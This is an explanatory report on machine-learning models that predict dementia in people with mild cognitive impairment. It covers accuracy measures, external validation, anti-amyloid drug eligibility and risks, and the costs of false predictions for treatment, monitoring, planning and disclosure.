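# Machine-learning predictions of dementia in people with mild cognitive impairment: how far they can be trusted in clinical use, and the checks they need

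## What does it mean to predict conversion from mild cognitive impairment to dementia?

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that is greater than age explains but leaves a person largely independent in daily life. Some people with MCI develop dementia within a few years, while many others remain stable or return to normal. Doctors cannot easily tell these groups apart at a first visit, so researchers use machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in the records of earlier patients and applies them to new patients. Grueso and Viejo-Sobera (2021), in *Machine learning methods for predicting progression from mild cognitive impairment*, reviewed 116 studies from between 2010 and 2021 that tried this with brain scans.

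### MCI, dementia and Alzheimer's disease

MCI differs from dementia in how well a person manages everyday life. Someone with MCI may take longer than before to pay bills, cook or shop, and may make more mistakes. Under the Brazilian Academy of Neurology's *Criteria for the diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease*, this is still MCI as long as the person stays independent with minimal help. In *The diagnosis of dementia due to Alzheimer’s disease*, McKhann, Knopman and colleagues (2011) set out criteria for dementia that they drew up for two US bodies. Under these criteria, a person has dementia when the symptoms interfere with work or usual activities, mark a decline from an earlier level, affect at least two areas such as memory and language, and are not better explained by delirium or a major psychiatric disorder.

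McKhann and colleagues call the distinction between MCI and dementia a clinical judgment, which a skilled clinician makes after hearing about the patient's daily affairs from the patient and from someone who knows them well. No scan or blood test determines which of the two a patient has. The models predict conversion, which is a diagnosis of dementia in someone who had MCI at the start. Conversion therefore depends on the clinician's judgment, and mistakes in that judgment carry over into the data.

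In Alzheimer's disease, amyloid protein builds up in the brain as plaques and tau protein as tangles. The disease can cause dementia, but it starts long before. *Revised criteria for the diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer’s disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) defines it by its biology alone. According to that paper, doctors can detect the disease through biomarkers (measured signs of disease) before symptoms appear, and its whole course may span up to 30 years. In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (2024), another panel of specialists, the International Working Group, objects to a purely biological definition and keeps the name for people who also have symptoms. The dispute matters less for MCI than for healthy people because both groups regard a person with MCI and Alzheimer's biomarkers as having symptomatic disease, as Rossini and Pappalettera (2026) point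 out in *Should all MCI with Alzheimer’s biological diagnosis receive anti-amyloid therapy?*

Dementia often has causes other than Alzheimer's disease, such as damaged blood vessels or Lewy body disease. Padilla, Zsadanyi and colleagues (2026), in *The predictive power of neuropsychological measures in MCI*, followed 349 patients at a Barcelona memory clinic for about three years. Among the 78 who developed dementia and had a listed cause, only 32 were diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. A model that predicts conversion to Alzheimer's dementia therefore predicts a different outcome from one that predicts conversion to any dementia. Most published models predict only conversion to Alzheimer's dementia. This was the outcome in 56 of the 62 studies that Vermeulen, Andersson and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models predicting conversion*.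 Having Alzheimer's biomarkers also doesn't mean that dementia is close. Rossini and Pappalettera report that 107 of 178 people with MCI and abnormal amyloid in an Italian cohort had not converted after three years.

### How many people convert

Researchers most often report that 10 to 15% of people with mild cognitive impairment convert to dementia each year, according to Vermeulen and colleagues. Among older people in general, the rate is 1 to 2% a year, according to *Reversible predictors of reversion from mild cognitive impairment to normal cognition*. At a steady 10 to 15% a year, 27 to 39% of a group would convert within three years, and recent clinic cohorts fall inside that range. In Barcelona 37.8% converted, and Lombardo, Caraglia and colleagues (2026), in *Mild cognitive impairment-to-Alzheimer’s dementia progression risk*, found that 29.6% did across 19 Italian memory clinics.

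Conversion to dementia slows with time. Rossini and Pappalettera summarise a 2025 meta-analysis of 66 clinical studies in which 41.5% of patients converted. The yearly rate was 13.1% in studies with three years of follow-up and 7.8% in those with more than five. One likely reason is that the people closest to dementia convert first, which leaves a lower-risk group.

The conversion rate depends at least as much on where researchers find their participants. People at a memory clinic are there because they, their family or their doctor noticed a problem, whereas a community survey also includes people who never sought help. *Rate of progression of mild cognitive impairment to dementia*, a 2009 meta-analysis, gives an annual conversion rate of 9.6% in specialist clinics and 4.9% in the community.

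Takabatake, Ohara and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition and their contributing factors*, drew on unusually complete community surveys, which reached over 90% of residents aged 65 or older in the Japanese town of Hisayama. They followed 380 cases of MCI for five years. By then, 31.3% had returned to normal cognition, 26.8% still had MCI, 27.9% had dementia and 14.0% had died. Outcomes differed greatly by age. Among those under 75, half returned to normal and 14.6% developed dementia, while among those 75 and over, 21.8% returned to normal and 34.2% developed dementia. In the Barcelona clinic, by contrast, only 3.4% returned to normal in about three years.

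A return to normal can be temporary. Of the Hisayama residents who had recovered by the five-year survey, 48.1% were still normal five years later, while 32.7% had MCI again and 5.8% had dementia. In *Higher risk of progression to dementia in mild cognitive impairment cases*, Roberts, Knopman and colleagues (2014) also found a raised risk of dementia among people who had returned to normal, in a US cohort aged 70 and older.

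### What goes into a prediction

The cheapest inputs are age, sex, education and pencil-and-paper tests. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a short screening test with a maximum score of 30. The Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is a clinician's grading of how far memory and thinking problems have progressed. The Italian study enrolled people with an MMSE above 24 and a CDR of 0.5, and its definition of dementia included a CDR of 1. One MMSE score is weak evidence of whether someone will develop dementia. The Cochrane review *Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) for the early detection of dementia* found no support for a substantial role for a single test on its own. Longer batteries test memory, language, attention and spatial skills in more detail; the one in Barcelona took an hour.

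Blood tests come next in cost. One identifies the patient's version of the APOE gene, whose ε4 variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Another measures p-tau217, a form of tau that indicates Alzheimer's pathology. In 2024, Jack and colleagues judged some p-tau217 blood tests to be as accurate as approved spinal fluid tests. They judged that other blood markers fell short of the 90% accuracy they require for diagnosis.

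Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) costs more and measures the volume of the hippocampus, a structure essential for new memories that shrinks as Alzheimer's disease advances. Lombardo and colleagues counted a hippocampus as abnormal if its volume was in the lowest 5% for the patient's age. A cerebrospinal fluid (CSF) test measures amyloid and tau in fluid that a doctor draws from the lower back by lumbar puncture. The most expensive input is positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that follows a radioactive tracer through the brain. Amyloid PET shows amyloid deposits, and FDG-PET shows how much glucose each region uses.

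### How a model is built

To train a model, researchers need data on people who had all these measurements at the start and whose later course is known. Few datasets qualify, and 55 of the 62 studies that Vermeulen and colleagues reviewed used the same one, the public database of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). ADNI is a North American research cohort of healthy volunteers, people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's dementia, and the database holds their scans, genetic data and test scores.

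ADNI was designed for biomarker research, and Lombardo and colleagues contrast it with cohorts that take patients as they come to a clinic. Its participants have had many years of education. In the ADNI data in *Dissecting the clinical and pathological prognosis of MCI patients*, people with stable MCI (MCI that had not become dementia) were on average 77 years old and had almost 16 years of education. The Barcelona patients averaged 10 to 11 years of education, and in Hisayama 40 to 50% of those with MCI had nine years or fewer.

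To build a model, researchers start with baseline data, the measurements from one early visit. They then choose a prediction horizon, the period that the prediction covers, most often two or three years. They label each person a "converter" if they were diagnosed with dementia within that period and "stable" if they were not. These choices affect the task more than one might expect. In the development studies that Vermeulen and colleagues reviewed, the share of converters ranged from 16.8% to 65.6%, and the studies at both extremes used data from ADNI. The research teams had presumably selected different participants and followed them for different lengths of time.

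Training comes next. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, shows the principle:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁, x₂, … are the patient's measurements, and each b is a weight. The computer searches for the weights that bring the calculated risks closest to what happened to the patients in the training data. Padilla and colleagues used a variant that keeps the weights small, so that chance patterns in a small dataset have less influence. More complex methods replace the weighted sum with something more flexible. The support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two groups of patients, was the most common in the studies that Grueso and Viejo-Sobera reviewed. Neural networks can use the scan itself as input.

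Testing a model on the patients it was trained on tends to make it look more accurate than it is, so researchers test it on patients they held out of training. When the dataset is small, they often use cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they split the patients into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The test patients still come from the same cohort as the training patients. External validation is more demanding because it tests the finished model on patients from a cohort that played no part in building it.

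A yes/no classifier of this kind requires data on everyone's outcome at the prediction horizon, but some people move away, fall ill or stop coming before then. The Barcelona study included only patients with a follow-up visit, yet only about 60% had one at three years. Padilla and colleagues used a four-year visit for another 22% and had only two years of data for the remaining 18%. A patient in that last group who developed dementia after 30 months would count as a non-converter.

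Survival models avoid this problem because they predict the time until conversion. The most common is the Cox model, which Lombardo and colleagues chose for Italian patients whom they examined every six months:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The hazard h(t) is the rate of conversion at time t among people who have not yet converted, and h₀(t) is the rate for a reference patient. To find the weights, the computer goes through the conversions in order of time and compares each person who converts with everyone still under observation at that moment. Someone who leaves after 18 months without dementia is included in every comparison up to month 18 and in none after it, so the model still uses the data from those months. The method assumes that people who leave have the same risk of conversion as similar people who stay, which is false if patients drop out because they are getting worse.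 Death needs separate treatment because people who die can no longer convert, and 14% of the Hisayama group died within five years. Takabatake and colleagues checked their results with a model that treats death and dementia as competing outcomes.

### How to read the accuracy figures

A classifier usually produces a risk, and a threshold turns that risk into a yes or a no. In Barcelona the threshold was 0.436. Of the 132 patients who converted, 69.7% (about 92) scored above it; this share is the sensitivity. Of the 217 who did not convert, 83.9% (about 182) scored below it; this share is the specificity. A lower threshold would catch more converters but raise more false alarms. Padilla and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a rule that weights the two equally regardless of how much a missed case or a false alarm would harm the patient.

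The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random converter above a random non-converter, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Barcelona model had an AUC of 0.816. Pairing each of its 132 converters with each of its 217 non-converters gives 28,644 pairs, and the converter had the higher predicted risk in about 23,400 of them. Harrell's C, or concordance, is the version for survival models. In the Italian study it was 72% with clinical and sociodemographic data and rose to 82% when Lombardo and colleagues added cognitive tests and biomarkers. Because the patients and the measures differ, these results do not show that Barcelona's hour of testing matches the full set of Italian scans and spinal taps. Both measures assess only ranking, not calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the share of patients who actually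 convert.

A patient who has just received a positive prediction needs another number: the chance that it is right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that come true. The negative predictive value is the same for negative predictions. Both depend on how common conversion is among the patients in question. With p for the share who convert:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

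Suppose two clinics each use the same model, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%, on 1,000 patients. In the first clinic, 40% of patients develop dementia within the prediction period, close to the pooled figure from the 66 clinical studies. In the second, 15% do, about what the community rate of 4.9% a year would produce over three years.

| Of 1,000 patients | 40% convert | 15% convert |
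|---|---|---|
| Converters with a positive prediction | 320 | 120 |
| Converters with a negative prediction | 80 | 30 |
| Non-converters with a positive prediction | 150 | 212 |
| Non-converters with a negative prediction | 450 | 638 |
| Positive predictive value | 320 of 470 (68%) | 120 of 332 (36%) |
| Negative predictive value | 450 of 530 (85%) | 638 of 668 (96%) |

When 40% of patients convert to dementia, about two in three of the model's positive predictions are right. If only 15% convert, and the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, just over one in three are right, because there are fewer converters to find and more non-converters to flag by mistake. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may well change too.

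In the clinic with few converters, 96% of the model's negative predictions are right, but this is less impressive than it looks because 85% of the patients would have stayed free of dementia anyway. Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is even more misleading. The model's accuracy in this clinic is 76%, while a doctor who told every patient that they would not convert would be right 85% of the time without identifying anyone at risk.

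## Which decisions would a prediction change, and what would a wrong one cost?

A doctor could use a prediction of whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop dementia in four decisions: whether to offer a drug that removes amyloid from the brain, how often to see the patient, what to advise about care and money, and whether to tell the patient the risk. A wrong prediction is either a false alarm, for someone who would not have developed dementia within the period the prediction covers, or a false reassurance, for someone who does. The harm from each error depends heavily on which decision the doctor bases on it.

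### Who can have an anti-amyloid drug

Lecanemab (Eisai) and donanemab (Eli Lilly) are intravenous antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain. Eligibility depends on the patient's current stage of disease and on confirmed amyloid. *Donanemab: Appropriate use recommendations*, from a US workgroup of specialists, limits the drug to people with MCI or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's disease who score 20 to 30 on the MMSE and have a positive PET scan or CSF test. *Lecanemab: Appropriate Use Recommendations* covers the same two stages and also requires confirmed amyloid.

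Predicted conversion to dementia is not among these criteria. A patient with MCI and amyloid qualifies even if a model estimates the risk at 10%, and an estimate of 90% does not qualify someone without amyloid. The remaining criteria for donanemab mostly concern safety. Doctors should test for the APOE gene before treatment and have an MRI scan from the past 12 months. They should not treat anyone with more than four microbleeds, iron deposits on the brain's surface from earlier bleeding, or major blood vessel damage that contributes to the symptoms.

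### How much the drugs help

The main evidence for each drug comes from one large trial, about 18 months long, that measured decline on an 18-point version of the CDR, on which a higher score is worse. In Clarity AD, the lecanemab trial, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points and patients on placebo by 1.66, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. In TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, the donanemab trial, the figures were 1.72 and 2.42, a difference of 0.70 points, or 29%. The drugs delay progression to moderate Alzheimer's disease by about four to six months, according to *NHS Rejects Donanemab and Lecanemab in Final Draft Alzheimer's Guidance* (2025), a summary of British guidance by the pharmacy company Ashtons.

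Cochrane's independent 2026 review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, is much less favourable. It pooled 17 company-funded trials with 20,342 participants and concludes that after 18 months anti-amyloid antibodies have a trivial effect on cognition and dementia severity, and at best a small effect on daily functioning.

Many specialists rejected that conclusion. Healthed's *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review* points out that the review covered seven drugs but included only one trial each of lecanemab and donanemab. Susan Kohlhaas, research director of the charity Alzheimer's Research UK, told Nursing in Practice that much of the evidence came from drugs that companies had abandoned after failed trials. This objection is fair, because the trials of lecanemab and donanemab are a better guide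 to what those two drugs do than an average over all seven. But the effects in those two trials were still small, and doctors can reasonably disagree about whether half a point on an 18-point scale matters to a patient.

The benefit might grow with longer treatment. In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Wirkung und Sicherheit von Lecanemab können über fünf Jahre erhalten bleiben* reported that lecanemab's effect may last for five years. But Clarity AD had a placebo group for only the first 18 months, so later estimates depend on comparisons with untreated patients from other studies.

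### Brain swelling and bleeding

The main danger is amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), which doctors detect on MRI. ARIA-E is swelling, and ARIA-H is bleeding, usually in the form of microbleeds. *Safety and effectiveness of the anti‐amyloid monoclonal antibody (mAb) drug lecanemab* gives these figures from Clarity AD:

| | Lecanemab | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Infusion reactions | 26.4% | 7.4% |
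| ARIA-E (swelling) | 12.6% | 1.7% |
| ARIA-H (bleeding) | 17.3% | 9.0% |
| Any serious adverse event | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Stopped treatment because of an adverse event | 6.9% | 2.9% |

Donanemab had higher rates of ARIA in its own trial, where 24.0% of patients had ARIA-E, against 2.1% on placebo, and 31.4% had ARIA-H, against 13.6% on placebo. Most ARIA causes no symptoms and clears up in about ten weeks, according to *Amyloid-beta antibody treatment in Alzheimer’s disease*. Symptoms, when they occur, are usually headache or confusion, but some patients have seizures and a few have died. Rates in ordinary practice can be as high as in the trials. *Demographic and Clinical Characteristics of Patients Treated With Lecanemab* reports ARIA in 98 of 318 patients, and about half of those 98 had bleeding alone.

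The risk of swelling depends strongly on the APOE gene. In Clarity AD, 5.4% of treated patients without the ε4 variant had this swelling (ARIA-E), compared with 10.9% of those with one copy and 32.6% of those with two. Carriers are common among people who seek treatment. In *Clinical evidence and biological considerations in the clinical use of lecanemab*, Honig, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) report that 46% of the genotyped patients at their New York centre had one copy and 13% had two.

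Gentler dosing may reduce the risk of ARIA. Eight Korean centres raised the lecanemab dose step by step, with a lower maximum for ε4 carriers. *APOE‐guided lecanemab dosing dissociates ARIA‐E from ARIA‐H* reports ARIA-E in 2.0% of non-carriers and 6.2% of people with two copies. The odds were therefore about three times as high in people with two copies as in non-carriers, compared with more than eight times as high in Clarity AD and among Japanese patients in routine care. The Korean study had no randomised comparison group, so it can't establish that the dosing made the difference. *Comment by European Alzheimer’s Disease Consortium (EADC) investigators on the negative recommendation* notes that a lower starting dose of donanemab also led to less ARIA in both carriers and non-carriers.

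### Where patients can get the drugs

US regulators first approved lecanemab in January 2023, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, has covered it since that July. Regulators have also approved donanemab. Honig and colleagues report that usage recommendations and insurers' criteria still restrict access.

The European Union has approved both drugs, as Cuatro's *La UE aprueba dos medicamentos para Alzheimer* (2026) reported in September, although its medicines committee had at first recommended against donanemab. Each member state decides separately whether to pay for them. Spain upheld its refusal to fund either drug in October 2026 (Redacción Médica, *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer*, 2026). On 25 November the Danish Medicines Council declined to recommend donanemab as a standard treatment, citing serious side effects and uncertainty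 about how much the drug delays decline (B.T., *Medicinrådet anbefaler ikke Eli Lilly-medicin mod Alzheimers*, 2026). In Germany, by contrast, doctors have used both drugs for just over a year (Apotheke Adhoc, *Alzheimer*).

The UK has licensed both lecanemab and donanemab, but its National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) rejected them for public funding in June 2025 because it judged the benefit too modest for the cost. Appeal panels then upheld several of the manufacturers' complaints, including that NICE's committee had underestimated the burden on carers (Alzheimer Europe, *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals*, 2026). The committees met for a fourth time in the summer, and the companies were in talks with NICE in July (Marshall, *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*, 2026). In November the health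 service still did not routinely fund either drug, according to *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block*, BriefTea's summary of a Telegraph report.

### What a prognosis would add to the treatment decision

For a patient who qualifies and can get the drug, a prognosis could help in judging whether it is worth taking. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug lowered the rate of conversion to dementia by 30% in everyone. The figure has to be assumed because the main outcome of both trials was decline on a scale, not conversion. A patient's risk of dementia within three years would fall from 50% to about 38%, or from 15% to about 11%. To prevent one conversion in that time, doctors would have to treat about nine patients at the higher risk or about 24 at the lower. Every patient treated would face the infusions and the risk of ARIA.

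This argument has two weaknesses. First, a high predicted risk may be a sign of advanced disease, in which the drugs seem to work less well. On the main scale of TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, donanemab slowed decline by 35% in patients with low or medium levels of tau in the brain, but by only 22% when the analysis included patients with high levels. Second, many models use APOE as an input and assign higher risks to ε4 carriers, who are also the patients most likely to have brain swelling from the drugs. A high predicted risk can therefore indicate both a greater potential benefit from treatment and a greater risk of harm.

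A false alarm on its own should not lead to treatment, because the patient still needs a positive amyloid test. Someone without amyloid would go through an unnecessary lumbar puncture or PET scan and the worry that comes with it. A false alarm is more serious for a patient who has amyloid but would have remained stable, like most of the amyloid-positive Italian patients whom Rossini and Pappalettera describe. Over 18 months, that patient would have repeated MRI scans and about 39 infusions of lecanemab, one every two weeks, or about 20 of donanemab, one every four weeks. Some of this treatment might still help, since a person who is stable for three years may develop dementia in the fifth.

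If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will not develop dementia, the doctor could skip the amyloid test or the patient could turn the drug down. People with mild dementia still qualify for the drug, and those with moderate dementia do not, so a clinic that keeps seeing the patient has time to correct the mistake. In the meantime, the patient loses part of a benefit that amounts to only a few months, or almost nothing if Cochrane's conclusion is right.

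### How often to see the patient

Clinics could see high-risk patients more often and low-risk patients less often. Mistakes here do little harm as long as there is a next visit. A false alarm means extra appointments and testing for the patient, perhaps an hour each time with a battery like the one in Barcelona, and fewer appointments for others. A patient who is wrongly judged low-risk and comes back in 12 months instead of six may get a diagnosis half a year late.

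The serious danger is that a clinic discharges patients because their predicted risk is low. A patient who later develops dementia then has to notice the decline and ask for a new referral, and dementia makes both harder. People who live alone are the most vulnerable, since there may be nobody else to notice. A low predicted risk is therefore a better reason to space visits further apart than to stop them.

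### Planning care, money and work

People who may lose the ability to make decisions have good reason to make some of them early. *Are Guidelines Needed for the Diagnosis and Management of Incipient Alzheimer's Disease* argues for telling patients about MCI and its risks while they can still understand the options and arrange their finances, care and living situation. A patient who is falsely reassured can miss this chance. If they lose legal capacity before choosing someone to act for them, a court may have to appoint someone.

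A false alarm does more harm if it leads the patient to do something they can't easily undo. A will or a power of attorney is useful to any older person, so a patient who arranges one loses little if dementia never comes. Selling a house or retiring early is much harder to reverse.

Other people's reactions can do damage too. Jan Runar Eliassen spoke at a workshop about being diagnosed with dementia at 45 (Alzheimer Europe, 2026). He lost his job very soon afterwards, and with it much of his confidence and sense of identity, although he would have preferred to stay on in an adapted role. He had a diagnosis, not a prediction, but an employer might react in the same way to a high predicted risk. If the prediction was a false alarm, the person would have lost the job over a dementia they were not going to develop.

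A prediction could also affect driving and insurance. British drivers must report a dementia diagnosis to the licensing agency. A predicted risk could prompt a family to take away the car keys even though it is not a diagnosis. In the United States, federal law bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic results such as APOE status. The law does not cover life insurance or long-term care insurance, and long-term care insurance is the policy a person at risk of dementia might most want to buy.

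### What patients want to know

In *What is a ‘timely’ diagnosis?*, an Australian survey of health service users, 92% would want to learn of a dementia diagnosis as soon as possible, most often to "make the most of life". The other 8% would prefer to hear later or never, most often to avoid unnecessary worry. All 38 patients in *Amnestic MCI Patients’ Perspectives toward Disclosure of Amyloid PET Results* wanted the result of their amyloid scan, both to understand the state of their brain and to make decisions about things like inheritance tax or moving to a smaller house. They saw emotional strain as the main drawback of knowing, but said not knowing would be hard too. These patients had volunteered for a trial that included the scan, so they were probably keener to know than most.

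Unlike those two studies, *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia* (Vermeulen, Roudijk and colleagues, 2024) asked about a prediction, which is less certain than a diagnosis or a scan. Its participants were Dutch people aged 60 to 75 who were asked to imagine having MCI. In an online survey with 285 usable responses, 55.5% wanted a prediction of whether they would develop dementia, 24.2% did not and 20.3% were neutral. In a separate set of 41 interviews, 85.4% wanted one.

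The researchers also estimated how a prediction would change quality of life. In the interviews, they asked people to choose between ten years that began with MCI and a shorter life in full health, and they varied the shorter life until the person had no preference. Someone who thinks that seven and a half healthy years are as good as the ten years with MCI gives those years a value of 0.75. The online participants chose between pairs of situations, and the researchers used the interviews to convert these choices to the same scale. MCI with no prediction and no treatment came out at 0.75. The other results were changes from that value:

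| Added to MCI | Change in quality of life |
|---|---|
| Low predicted risk | +0.06 |
| Moderate predicted risk | −0.05 |
| High predicted risk | −0.18 |
| Medication available | +0.05 |
| Lifestyle programme available | +0.13 |

A high predicted risk lowered quality of life three times as much as a low one raised it. On these figures, it would take three low predictions to offset the loss from each high one, even without counting moderate predictions.

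The figures probably overstate the harm of being told. The interviewers described a future in which the person had a given chance of living with dementia during the last five years, so the fall of 0.18 includes the prospect of dementia itself, which a high-risk patient faces whether or not a doctor mentions it. The participants were also imagining MCI, and people who have a condition tend to adapt and to rate it less harshly than the public does. Vermeulen and colleagues cite a German study in which people who learned they had a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease showed no significant increase in fear, while those with a reduced risk felt better.

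### Is a prognosis worth having if it changes no treatment?

A prediction will not change treatment for many people with MCI, because they have no amyloid, cannot safely take the drugs, or live where nobody will pay for them. Those in favour of telling them anyway point out that patients value knowledge for its own sake and for planning. Participants in the Dutch study mentioned arrangements with family, advance care planning and more certainty about the future. Saying nothing can also do harm, since people with MCI already know that something is wrong and may imagine worse than the truth. Doctors have tended to withhold more information than patients would like, according to *Diagnostic disclosure in Alzheimer's Disease*, an older review.

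One argument against giving patients a prediction is that they cannot unlearn a high risk. If no treatment follows, no medical benefit offsets the distress, and some of those distressed will never develop dementia. In a group where 15% progress to dementia, a model like the one in the earlier example gives about two false alarms for every correct positive prediction. People who want to know their future may not want a prediction if positive ones are wrong more often than right, and the surveys provide little evidence of how people feel about errors on this scale. Vermeulen and colleagues told participants that predictions are imperfect, but left accuracy out of the choices because they thought it would make the questions too difficult.

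The evidence supports giving a prognosis only to patients who want one, and only if the model is accurate enough in patients like them. Vermeulen and colleagues recommend that doctor and patient decide together whether to seek a prognosis before any prognostic testing. Deciding first matters because about a quarter of the people in their survey did not want a prediction, and patients may come across a risk score in their medical record without having asked for one.

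## How accurate are the models in patients they were not built on?

A model that predicts dementia well in the patients its developers studied may do worse at another clinic, where the patients, the tests and the doctors differ. Few researchers have checked whether this happens. In the largest evaluations on new cohorts of people with MCI, the AUC or its time-to-event version, Harrell's C, was about 0.75. Given one random patient who develops dementia and one who does not, such a model assigns the higher risk to the first about three times in four. This is much better than guessing, but well below the 0.90 or more that many papers report.

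### How few models have had an outside test

The review by Vermeulen and colleagues covers 62 studies published up to January 2024. It includes only models that combine at least two kinds of data, such as scans and memory tests, and predict at least two years ahead. In 47 studies, researchers built a model and tested it only on people from the same dataset. In 11, they built a model and also, by the reviewers' definition, validated it externally. In the other four, they tested an existing model.

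The reviewers graded every study with PROBAST, a standard checklist for bias in prediction research, and judged all 62 to be at high risk of bias, so they found no externally validated model at low risk. The researchers often had too few patients who developed dementia for the number of measurements they tried, which makes it easy for a model to pick up chance patterns.

In the studies that only developed a model, the AUC or Harrell's C ranged from 0.71 to 0.98, and half of those with a figure in the review's tables reported 0.86 or more. In the studies that only tested an existing model, the range was 0.74 to 0.87. Comparing the two ranges doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses when it is used in new patients, because they mostly describe different models.

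The count of 11 externally validated models is also generous. In seven of those studies, researchers trained a model to tell ADNI's healthy participants from those with Alzheimer's dementia, then tested whether it could predict which of ADNI's MCI participants would convert. The test patients were new to the model, but they had joined under the same recruitment rules and gone through the same test protocols as the training participants. This is a useful check of whether the signs of established dementia also help to predict it, but it does not check whether the model works outside ADNI. Even within ADNI, AUCs varied widely, from 0.61 to 0.87 in the five studies that reported one.

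This approach can fail badly when the cohort changes as well. In Italy, Lombardo and colleagues used a classifier trained on earlier data to separate healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease by their electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. When they applied it to their own MCI patients, its AUC for conversion to Alzheimer's dementia was 0.50, the same as guessing.

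Testing models outside ADNI matters because its participants are unusual in more than their long education. According to Vermeulen and colleagues, 87% are white, and ADNI excluded people with other illnesses known to contribute to dementia. Most people with MCI in ordinary practice have other illnesses.

### What happened when researchers changed the cohort

The most useful evidence comes from models tested both on the patients they were built on and on other patients. Devanand and colleagues built one at a New York memory clinic in 2008, where it had an AUC of 0.95 in 126 patients. When they tested it in 2012 on 282 people, some of them from ADNI, the AUC was 0.87, and the share of correct predictions fell from 90% to 77%.

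Between 2017 and 2019, van Maurik and colleagues published three studies in which they tested models in cohorts other than the ones they were built on, which was unusual at the time. All three used Cox models, and the figures here come from Vermeulen and colleagues' review. In the first study, the researchers built a model on 525 patients from a memory clinic in Amsterdam, using demographic data, cognitive scores, MRI and spinal fluid. It did no worse in 295 ADNI participants, with a Harrell's C of 0.73 compared with 0.70 in Amsterdam. In the second, they built a model that also used PET scans on 411 ADNI participants and tested it in 107 Amsterdam patients, where Harrell's C fell from 0.82 to 0.76.

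The third and largest study combined 2,611 people with MCI from ADNI, the Amsterdam clinic, a Swedish study and a European collection of cohorts. The researchers trained the model on three of these sources and tested it on the one they had left out. Harrell's C was 0.74, although the share of people who developed dementia ranged from 32.7% to 54.9% across the sources. Hall and colleagues also reached 0.74 in a separate 2015 study of 875 people from ADNI and three European cohorts.

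Some outside tests gave higher scores. A different tool had an AUC of 0.82 in 211 Amsterdam patients, and a Swedish model from 2012 reached 0.92, but its test set had only 83 MCI patients. Small tests can give high or low scores by chance. The large tests agree closely, so an AUC of about 0.75 is the best estimate of what a clinic could expect from models of that period.

The difference between an AUC of 0.75 and one of 0.90 is large in practice. Suppose predicted risks follow bell curves of equal width among converters and non-converters, and a clinic sets the threshold so that sensitivity and specificity are equal. Both would then be about 68% at an AUC of 0.75 and about 82% at an AUC of 0.90. If 30% of the clinic's patients convert, 48% of positive predictions would be right at an AUC of 0.75 and 66% at 0.90. With the weaker model, slightly more than half of the patients who received a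 positive prediction would not develop dementia over the period.

### New results from 2026

New figures for MCI from Italy, Sweden and the United States came out in 2026. They widen the evidence beyond ADNI, but the Italian and Swedish teams tested their models only on the patients they had used to build them.

The Italian study, INTERCEPTOR, has the better design of those two. Italy's medicines agency and health ministry launched it in 2018 to find a way to sort MCI patients by risk, partly with expensive new drugs in mind. The clinics followed patients for up to three years, and two experts who had not seen the biomarker results confirmed each diagnosis of dementia. Of the 351 patients in the analysis, 85 developed Alzheimer's dementia, the outcome the model had to predict. Another 19 developed other dementias and counted as non-converters.

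Lombardo and colleagues estimated how much of the full model's Harrell's C of 0.82 came from fitting their own data too closely. They drew 500 random samples from their patients, with repeats allowed, and rebuilt the model in each. They measured how much worse each new model did on the original patients than on its own sample. After they subtracted the average loss, Harrell's C was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.82). This correction doesn't account for differences between countries or clinics, so a test on outside patients could give a lower figure. The team has said that such a test is under way.

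Lombardo and colleagues also set a threshold for high risk, a 44% chance of Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Calculated from their percentages, 81 people scored above the threshold and 52 of them developed dementia, as did another 29 who scored below it. They then tested the model on the 178 patients who met the European conditions for lecanemab, which require amyloid and exclude people with two copies of the APOE ε4 variant. Harrell's C in this group was 0.77 before any correction. The model probably ranks these patients less well because they all have amyloid, so one of its main inputs varies less between them. They are also the patients whose treatment decisions might be affected by a prognosis.

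*Machine learning prediction of dementia conversion in mild cognitive impairment* (2026), a Gothenburg study by Thorvaldsson, Svensson and colleagues, reports the highest recent AUC, 0.94. The researchers followed 347 patients at one memory clinic for two to six years, and 84 developed dementia of any type. They compared 11 methods, using up to 54 measurements per patient, including spinal fluid tests and many cognitive tests. They tested each method by cross-validation, leaving out one patient at a time.

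The researchers reached the AUC of 0.94 by adding to the first-visit data the change in each patient's test scores over the next two years. At least 61 of the 84 dementia diagnoses were made at the two-year visit, so for most patients who developed dementia, the model used test results from about the time of the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. With first-visit data alone, the best AUC was 0.92.

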